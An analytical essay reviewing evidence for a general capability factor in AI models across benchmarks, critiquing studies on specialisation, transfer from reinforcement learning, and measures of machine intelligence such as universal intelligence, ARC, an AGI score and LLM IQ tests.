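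So release date inflates the general capability factor but does not account for all of it. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because date itself doesn't improve a model. Newer models usually have more compute, better data and better training methods, and adjusting for date removes part of the influence of all three. A linear adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of time. If progress suddenly speeds up on every benchmark, the newest models will score above the trend line on all of them, so scores will still correlate because of time.

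Release dates can even determine which benchmarks look alike. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, which uses Epoch AI's data, describes a first attempt that grouped benchmarks by release date, and therefore by which models had been run on them, instead of by what they tested.

### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also argued that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate science:

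| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first took the same approach, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. Some trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and others focused on code or the use of software tools.

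The last figure is very weak evidence because, with four models and four benchmarks, random scores would also give a first component that explains a little over 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

He puts more weight on the earlier fall. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes the fall to real differences in how developers built their models, because a six-month period leaves little time for a trend. But the second period lasted 13 months and included Llama 2, which scored 0 on his 0-to-100 scale of general capability, and GPT-4, which scored 58.

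A narrower range of models could produce the same fall. In the example with standard deviations of 15 and 5, the first component would account for 92% of the variance across five benchmarks. If the spread in overall level halves to 7.5 points and the unrelated differences stay the same, that share drops to 75%, although no model has become more specialised. Krakauer's explanation may still be right, but comparing two groups of seven models can't establish it.

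He also reports that the first component changed direction by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, joined the sample. He takes this as a sign that general ability came to mean something different once models could use tools. But the change is tiny, and the component gives each benchmark nearly the same weight as before. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, so most of the change seems to depend on that model's scores.

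### Specialised abilities beneath the general factor

Krakauer claims that the general factor conceals specialised abilities, and that gains in one come at the expense of another. When he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

This result follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its standardised scores. A model's five remainders must then add up to zero, so if it is above its own average on some benchmarks, it must be below it on others.

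For the same reason, the sum of the remainders has no variance. If each remainder has variance v and the average covariance between two of them is c, then

5v + 20c = 0,

where 20 counts each of the ten pairs twice. The average correlation, c/v, is therefore −0.25. It would be about −0.25 if models' strengths were entirely random, and also if every model were improving at everything. Krakauer's −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off.

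Only the deviations from this average are informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution", meaning the ability to carry out a procedure step by step.

Difficulty might explain the grouping just as well. School arithmetic is easier than graduate science, so scores on it may rise early and level off near the maximum, while scores on the harder benchmark start to climb later. A single growing ability would then produce two groups of benchmarks, easy and hard. Kearns found something similar across model sizes. One of his three main factors, covering simple counting and sentiment, rose in fairly small models, while another, covering problems with many steps, appeared mostly in the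 largest.

The groups were not very stable either. Between the second and third periods, the remaining correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. In the four-benchmark data, four of the six pairs kept the same sign in both periods. Krakauer counts this as evidence of real trade-offs, but all four were negative, and with four benchmarks the average remaining correlation is forced down to about −0.33, so one would expect many signs to agree.

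The results of his own adjustment for date are also evidence against a trade-off. After he removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive, and even school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at 0.47. Models that scored higher than expected for their date in one tended to do so in the other.

### Tuning to known benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that they can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally. This can raise or lower the correlations between benchmark scores.

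Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If half the developers tune their models to both benchmarks and gain 10 points on each, the correlation rises from zero to 0.5. If different developers tune to different benchmarks, their gains are unrelated and weaken any existing correlation.

Leaked test questions can have similar effects, since a model may have memorised the answers during training. Zhu describes a check on a price index built from benchmark scores, in which removing the benchmarks flagged for leaks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. That makes leaks an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but the check wouldn't detect tuning that affected every benchmark.

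### One deep ability or many purchases?

Companies may also deliberately produce a general factor by paying for improvements in everything their customers want. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts this possible explanation with a single underlying ability.

The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases and then extracted principal components. The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were for benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and games, and they were all positive and fairly similar in size.

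The second component was only just larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weights to office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights to video, another visual test and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The method for filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the contrast, because it makes similar models look even more alike.

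Epoch AI asks whether the first component is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, there are many abilities, and developers have to work on each separately. Scores would still correlate, because a company with more money can do more work on all of them. Similarly, cities with higher tax revenue tend to have both better roads and better libraries, although repaving a road doesn't improve a library. In Thomson's terms, a larger budget would give a model more bonds of every kind.

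Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a weak second component is also compatible with a deep ability plus some specialised training, and Epoch AI makes only modest claims about the component.

Companies' purchases are more revealing. After a model has learned from text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the market for such tasks. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and an imitation of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had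 discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year.

AI companies are paying for training tasks that involve spreadsheets, expense reports and customer records, even though mathematics problems are cheap to make and easy to grade. This suggests that training on one kind of task doesn't improve all the others equally. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't carry over as well to other abilities. The spending doesn't prove that nothing carries over, since direct practice may just be the quicker way to learn a valuable task.

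Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not been trained on and checking whether the scores still correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this with card-sorting and hidden-token tests adapted from psychology. The combined scores did correlate with standard benchmarks, but outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained on.

### Does training in one domain improve others?

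Experiments provide more direct evidence. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains used for that training and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. One coding model gained 30 points in coding but lost 23 elsewhere.

Those models differed in many ways, so the team also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. Training on mathematics improved coding, and training on coding improved mathematics, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did improve mathematics and coding, which is hard to explain by similarity alone.

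*When Domains Interact* (2026) also reports uneven gains. Practice in any of four domains raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark by about 20 points. Science scores rose somewhat with practice in other domains, but logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with practice in the same domain. Because the mathematics gain appeared whichever domain the model practised, it may come from better use of mathematics the model had already learned from text.

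In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models from different companies on the same 48,000 mathematics problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*). Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. So whether practice in one subject improves performance in another depends on the model as well as on the subjects.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by a change in how often a model uses each of its problem-solving strategies. They gave one of the models 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three strategies before training and the same one in all 16 attempts afterwards. Such a change helps on a new task if the favoured strategies work there, but hurts if the task needs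 a strategy that training has made rare. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the untrained model's attempts at the same question, though some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample of its attempts.

Transfer is more dependable between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on just 1,700 coding tasks improved scores on all six outside coding benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the tasks, so tuning to known benchmarks is unlikely to explain those gains. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, from general office work to software engineering, and found that some of the improvement carried over. But the office training included command-line terminals, which programmers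 also use.

Practice in one domain therefore improves performance in some others, but not reliably enough to support the idea of a purely deep ability. These experiments all began with models already trained on large amounts of text, so they provide little evidence about whether that initial training creates a general ability. The model families that Ruan and colleagues studied provide better evidence because they had not yet had the later training. Initial training could produce most of a common ability, and later training could produce many of the differences between models.

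If so, correlations between benchmarks should weaken as companies spend more on the second stage, unless they all keep training the same skills. The correlations in Zhu's data from July 2026 are high and show no sign of weakening yet, but a fair test would compare models released at about the same time.

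## Measuring the breadth of machine ability, 2007 to 2026

Correlations between benchmarks describe a population of models, so they can't show how many different things any one model can do. To measure that, researchers need a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results. The rule matters as much as the list, because a system that is good at some tasks and bad at others can score high or low depending on how much each task counts.

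### Every environment a computer can simulate

The most ambitious measure uses an infinite list of environments. It comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions of intelligence by Binet, Sternberg and many others. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards.

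In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward this adaptability across as many environments as possible. They noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play well if somebody changed the rules, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

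Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

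There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they regarded a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. If an IQ test gives the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledged that the original measure was only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

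A more serious objection concerns the weights. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines disagree about which is simplest:

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
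| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Auction | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With machine 1, agent A scores 0.53 and agent B scores 0.45. With machine 2, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.64, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the reference machine, but they pointed out that switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but in the intelligence formula it changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

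Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They imagined an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so any agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999 on that machine, whatever it does in all other environments. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Hutter had helped to create the measure, and he and Leike called it "entirely subjective".

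Leike and Hutter suggest excluding these contrived machines as unnatural, but that would require a definition of a natural machine, and the one serious attempt they describe failed. Even an ordinary machine may give odd results. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score.

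### Equal averages, different spread

A total can also hide how a system earned it. Here are two invented systems that attempt tasks at six levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| System B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

System A can do nearly everything up to level 3 and almost nothing beyond it. System B solves some of the hardest tasks but fails some of the easiest, as expected of a specialist.

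Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe such systems with two numbers instead of one, capability and generality. Capability is how much of the difficulty scale a system covers. Both A and B cover three levels. Generality is how completely the system succeeds up to its limit. A perfectly general system would solve every task below a certain difficulty and none above it.

To put a number on this, one can measure how widely a system's successes and failures overlap along the scale:

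spread = √(2 × Σ(difficulty × success rate) − capability²).

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. If each level's difficulty is taken as its midpoint (0.5, 1.5 and so on), the sum is 4.6 for system A and 7.7 for system B. Their spreads are 0.45 and 2.53, so A has a generality of 2.2 and B has 0.4.

Each number describes a single system, so unlike g it doesn't depend on who else took the test. It also separates breadth from strength, since a weak system can be general and a strong one specialised. But it depends on who decides what is difficult. If a researcher rates difficulty by how many people fail, a model that can do advanced algebra but can't count overlapping shapes will look like a specialist. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since a pocket calculator would look perfectly general on a test of only arithmetic.

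### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become excellent at a task and remain unable to learn anything else. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly,

intelligence = skill gained at new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience),

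averaged over a range of tasks, with more credit for tasks that differ more from anything the system has met before. If two programs both learn to win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million, a leaderboard will rank them equal. By Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided it did not start with more knowledge.

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that show a pattern before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only very basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, so that people and machines would start on similar terms.

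A model can do very well on one version of ARC-AGI's unfamiliar puzzles and fail almost completely on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the second version. On the third, which puts models in unfamiliar environments where they have to plan over many steps, it scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show how well the best current ones do.

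Chollet's definition of intelligence depends partly on how much experience a system needs to learn a skill. The definition is hard to apply to language models because companies rarely disclose everything a model has trained on, so outsiders can't measure that experience.

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai drew a similar distinction in 2024 between intelligence and achievement. They defined intelligence, in both people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. Achievement is performance on tasks a person or system has learned or trained for. A pupil who solves a kind of puzzle she has never seen shows intelligence, but the same mark would show achievement if she had practised a hundred similar puzzles. They thought the evidence from AI models at the time pointed more to achievement than to intelligence.

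The distinction is useful but not sharp. A question may be worded in a new way but need a familiar method, or it may need two familiar methods in an unfamiliar combination. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they test people, since a child who has played with puzzle books will find a matrix test less novel than a child who has not.

### An AGI score based on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI* from psychology. They set the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult, whom a system must at least equal in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they divided ability into ten domains based on the CHC model, worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI. Kevin McGrew, who had helped to develop the CHC model, was a co-author.

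| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding rules, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
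| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

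Each domain has smaller parts, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding rules is worth 4 points, and adapting to a rule that changes without warning is worth 1. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for finding rules and missed the point for adapting. An assessor reads the description of a task, looks at the examples, and judges whether the system can do it. Because there is no fixed set of questions, developers can't simply train a model on the test, but two assessors may disagree about the same system.

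Neither model got any points for storing new memories. In one sample question, a model must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users can get round this weakness by pasting in all the relevant documents each time, which uses the model's large working memory instead. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these make a system look more general than it is. Web searches can similarly hide a model's tendency to invent facts.

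The definition covers only mental abilities, so a system could score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace. It also does not measure economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Few newer scores are available. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several generations of models have come out since, so the 57% score describes only one model in 2025.

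### Do equal weights make sense?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The CHC model groups tests by how people's scores on them correlate, and those correlations don't determine how much hearing a rhythm should count compared with solving an equation.

The choice of weights moderately affects GPT-5's total. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and 49% if memory storage, speed and working memory did instead. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in all ten domains.

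Adding the points up is a bigger assumption than weighting them equally, because it allows a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero, because it has no points for memory storage. A milder rule averages the square roots of the domain scores and squares the result. That lowers GPT-5 from 57% to 49% and GPT-4, whose scores are more uneven, from 27% to 15%.

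How much strength in one domain should compensate for weakness in another depends on the purpose. A model that retains nothing from one day to the next can still translate a letter, but it would make a poor assistant on a months-long project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores along with the total.

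A list based on factor analysis can also leave out things that every adult can do but a machine can't. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding questions that hardly any adult would fail, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. There may be other such gaps that nobody has thought to test.

### Eighteen scales of demand

An overall score is also a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tried to solve this with a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

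The method rates each question on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Another scale measures how unusual the task is, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part, gives the range of ratings as 0 to 5. A simple sum gets a low rating for quantitative reasoning, and a proof from a mathematics Olympiad gets a high one. Written scoring guides define the levels, and the rating is automatic.

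The team applied this to 15 language models and 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves 90% of the questions at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5. This closely resembles the difficulty curve that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used in 2021, but with 18 kinds of difficulty.

One can predict a model's result on a new question by comparing its abilities with what the question demands. For example, a model with an ability of 3.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in chemistry will probably fail a question that needs level 3 reasoning and level 4 chemistry, and chemistry is the likely reason. Its average score on a science benchmark would not be enough to predict the failure or explain it.

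Microsoft reports that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded, because if a model solves 80% of the questions, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues provided a fairer test by comparing ADeLe with other prediction methods, including language models they had trained for the purpose. ADeLe did better, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it.

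The ratings also showed that some existing tests of logical reasoning need a lot of specialised knowledge, and that others cover only a narrow range of difficulty. This may explain why studies disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one.

Hard questions often involve several demands at once, so it is difficult to tell which one caused a failure. The 18 abilities are therefore less certain than the predictions, since a profile can predict well even if it links failures to the wrong scale. People devised the scales largely from ideas about human thinking, and the success of the predictions is evidence that such ideas can be useful for AI models, whether or not anything inside a model corresponds to them.

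### IQ tests for language models

Some researchers have given AI models IQ tests instead of using the new scales. Sherif Abdelkarim, Susanne Jaeggi (who led the 2008 dual n-back study) and three colleagues tested 18 language models with a set of IQ tests from 1996, which had 14 sections with verbal, numerical and visual problems. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

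The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters, had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest had 111 to 131. The best models reached an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual questions. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. No model answered more than 20% of the missing-number questions correctly, and every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

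The study tested older models, so the low scores don't describe what AI can do now. It is more interesting because it suggests that an IQ score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A gap of 22 points between verbal and visual scores isn't especially unusual. If the two correlate at 0.6 among people, about one person in ten has a gap at least that large in either direction. But a person with a visual IQ of 103 would be able to count at least some of the hidden shapes.

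The estimates also varied with the instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, precise and balanced modes, all using the same underlying model. The creative mode reached an IQ of up to 132 and the balanced mode scored lowest, so it is unclear which of the three results should count as the model's IQ.

### Measurement invariance

An IQ compares a person's test score with other people's scores. Assigning one to a machine assumes that the test measures the same thing in machines as in people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. A person and a machine with the same ability should have the same expected score. An English vocabulary test fails this condition if a researcher uses it to compare the reasoning of native speakers and recent immigrants, because equally good reasoners in the two groups will get different scores.

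Psychologists usually check this with a simple model of each test:

score = starting point + (loading × ability) + error.

Researchers first check that the same tests belong to the same factors in both groups, then that the loadings are equal, and finally that the intercepts are equal.

Suppose a person's test score is 50 + 10 × ability, where ability is the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. A person who scores 70 then has an ability of +2, or an IQ of 130. Suppose also that language models have seen many of the questions during training, which adds 20 points to every model's score. A model's score is then 70 + 10 × ability, so a model that scores 70 has an ability of 0, or an IQ of 100.

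In this example, the models can still be compared with one another because they all have the same advantage. If the loadings differ as well, even the gaps between models can't be interpreted on the human scale, so a difference of 10 points would no longer equal one human standard deviation.

A proper check of invariance needs many models and many people who have taken the same tests, and 18 models are far too few for 14 sections. But there are already signs that invariance fails. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people did much better on pattern puzzles as images, while models did better on them as text. Ilić and Gignac found that tests of the same broad CHC ability did not always group together in language models' scores. If the factors differ between people and models, the check fails at the first step, and an IQ for a model has no clear meaning.

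The individual results are still informative. A model that fails every hidden-shape question can't reliably count hidden shapes, at least in the format the researchers used. But its vocabulary score doesn't show that it can do other things that people with large vocabularies can usually do.

### Arguments for abandoning human categories

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes much further and calls applying CHC categories to language models a category error, like measuring the athleticism of a river. He tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on four CHC abilities and scored every answer twice, once by whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea.

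Across 1,800 answers, the exact-match and judge scores correlated at only 0.175. On questions of crystallised knowledge, all eight models in the results scored 100% on exact match, but the judge scored them between 25% and 62%. Reddy regards this as proof that human frameworks don't fit AI.

A fault in the scoring is a much more likely explanation. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge should have accepted nearly all of them. Reddy's example shows the opposite mismatch, in which a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France fails the exact match but passes the judge. The paper's abstract also reports exact-match accuracy "approaching zero" on crystallised tasks and, in the next sentence, perfect accuracy on them. On fluid reasoning, which showed no such anomaly, the two methods correlated at 0.685.

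His formal arguments also fail. He calculates that the chance of eight models all getting 50 questions right is about 1 in 10^120, but this treats every answer as a coin toss. If each model had a 99.9% chance of getting each question right, and the answers were independent, the chance would be 67%. He also states as a theorem that the general factor in language models shares nothing with human g, but he gives no proof and only lists four possible influences on the scores, such as training data and the wording of prompts. The causes of the general factor may well differ between models and humans, but an arithmetic test still shows whether a model can do arithmetic.

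In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop asking how intelligent a model is and measure how broadly and reliably it performs. They argue that this requires neither a fixed set of key tasks nor a hidden trait called intelligence. Part of their evidence is that models with high scores on ARC don't always do well in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weak evidence against ARC, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

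Dhar and colleagues are right that one can measure breadth without assuming a single cause. They cite Thomson's 1916 paper, which used dice to show that scores can be correlated without one. But this result doesn't rule out a general ability.

Their mathematics has several problems. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks, but later reject any measure that depends only on the average, because two models can have the same average and very different strengths, as systems A and B do. The average also depends on how often each task occurs, which raises the same problem as the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

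Dhar and colleagues then define generality as 1 divided by a spread, following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula for the spread penalises ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and another that solves everything up to difficulty 8 both have a spread of zero under the formula used for systems A and B, so both are perfectly general. The first has a generality of 0.43 under Dhar and colleagues' formula and the second only 0.15, although the second can do everything the first can and more.

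Finally, they claim to prove that testing a model on n tasks with m questions each gives an error of about 1/√(nm) when predicting its average on all tasks, including new ones. Their own earlier step gives a different result. Leaving out the constants, it is

error = 1/√m + 1/√n.

With 25 tasks and 10,000 questions per task, this comes to 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, whereas the claimed formula gives 0.002. The smaller figure would be roughly right for a model's average on the 25 tasks in the test. For tasks outside the test, extra questions soon stop reducing the error, and only a larger variety of tasks reduces it further.

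## Does the structure of human ability carry over to machines?

People who argue about the future of AI often borrow from the psychology of intelligence. Some take g as a sign that intelligence is one thing, which a machine can have more or less of. Others think a mind is a collection of separate abilities, which a machine need not acquire together. Both camps tend to treat three questions as one: what g shows about people, whether it applies to machines, and whether benchmark scores predict how a model will do on untested tasks.

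### Strength, football and IQ

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended general ability in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He argued that "intelligence" is shorthand for a set of correlated abilities, just as "strength" is. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, and one can say so without believing in an essence of strength. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, the word would be useless. It also stops being useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different things.

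Alexander's main evidence about people is that mathematical and verbal SAT scores correlate at 0.72, nearly as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands do (0.76). He then extended the argument to other species and AI. Humans would beat chimpanzees on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both. Bigger networks with more training data had improved at many things at once, so he expected a big enough one to be smarter than people in many ways, though perhaps not all.

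One reply to Alexander imagined a "football quotient", a total of scores for skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would be a useful measure of footballers. But GPT-4 would do very well on a written football test and couldn't take the physical one, while a trained monkey could take only the physical one. The reply attributed human g largely to people's shared design, since nearly everyone can see, remember, move and use language. It argued that there is no sensible answer to whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter.

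A shared design removes something that would weaken the correlations between test scores. If a third of people had been blind from birth, for example, they would fail every picture test however good they were with words. But a shared design can't produce correlations by itself, because only differences between test-takers can do that.

Alexander's argument works well for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which differ enormously in scale but not much in kind. It helps much less when comparing two leading models released in the same month, or a model with a person. People usually care about these harder comparisons, which are more like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger.

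### The order in which abilities arrive

*There is no IQ for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the view that AI progresses along a single scale. It says that people who hold this view expect "warning shots", moderately harmful failures that will come before any catastrophic ones and give governments time to act. The post's best evidence against the view is that AI abilities have come in a surprising order. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models could write rhyming poems when they still couldn't count the letter *i* in "inconspicuous".

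The post also concluded that AI has no g factor. Several readers objected that a g factor requires only that models better at one thing also be better at others, and later studies of benchmark scores support that objection. But the post was right about the order, which correlations can't predict because they leave out how hard a task is for the whole group.

AI abilities can correlate strongly across models and still look very uneven to us. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 50, 40 and 30 in counting letters, the two abilities correlate perfectly. Yet all three models are bad at counting letters, while a person who scores 60 in mathematics might score 99 in counting letters.

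One reader added that a strong g factor would make warning shots less likely. If dangerous skills are highly correlated, models will tend to acquire them together, and nobody will see one of them alone first. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the single scale reassuring, but it also leaves out how difficult each skill is. An easy dangerous skill could still appear years before a hard one, even if the two correlate at 0.9.

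### One system or many tools

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that intelligence consists of many tools. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defined it as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks the brain contains many useful modules and that most tasks need a lot of them. He noted that this would produce a g factor "even with independent module variation", which is essentially Thomson's argument from 1916.

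Hanson argued that if intelligence is a large stock of good modules, there is no single place to improve it, so one small project is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world within weeks. He compared people who fear such a project to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again attributed most of the value to specific tools, none of them fully general.

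In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that machines could reach superhuman general ability as a large set of services, including one that develops new services, so no single system would need to do everything. Companies already work this way. A chemist, an accountant and an engineer learn their jobs separately, because the jobs share little knowledge, and together they can run a plant that none of them could run alone. Drexler also distinguished learning from competence, since a system that could learn anything would still know no chemistry until it had studied some.

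He pointed out that a division of labour can also arise within a single system. In a 2017 translation network, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of the text.

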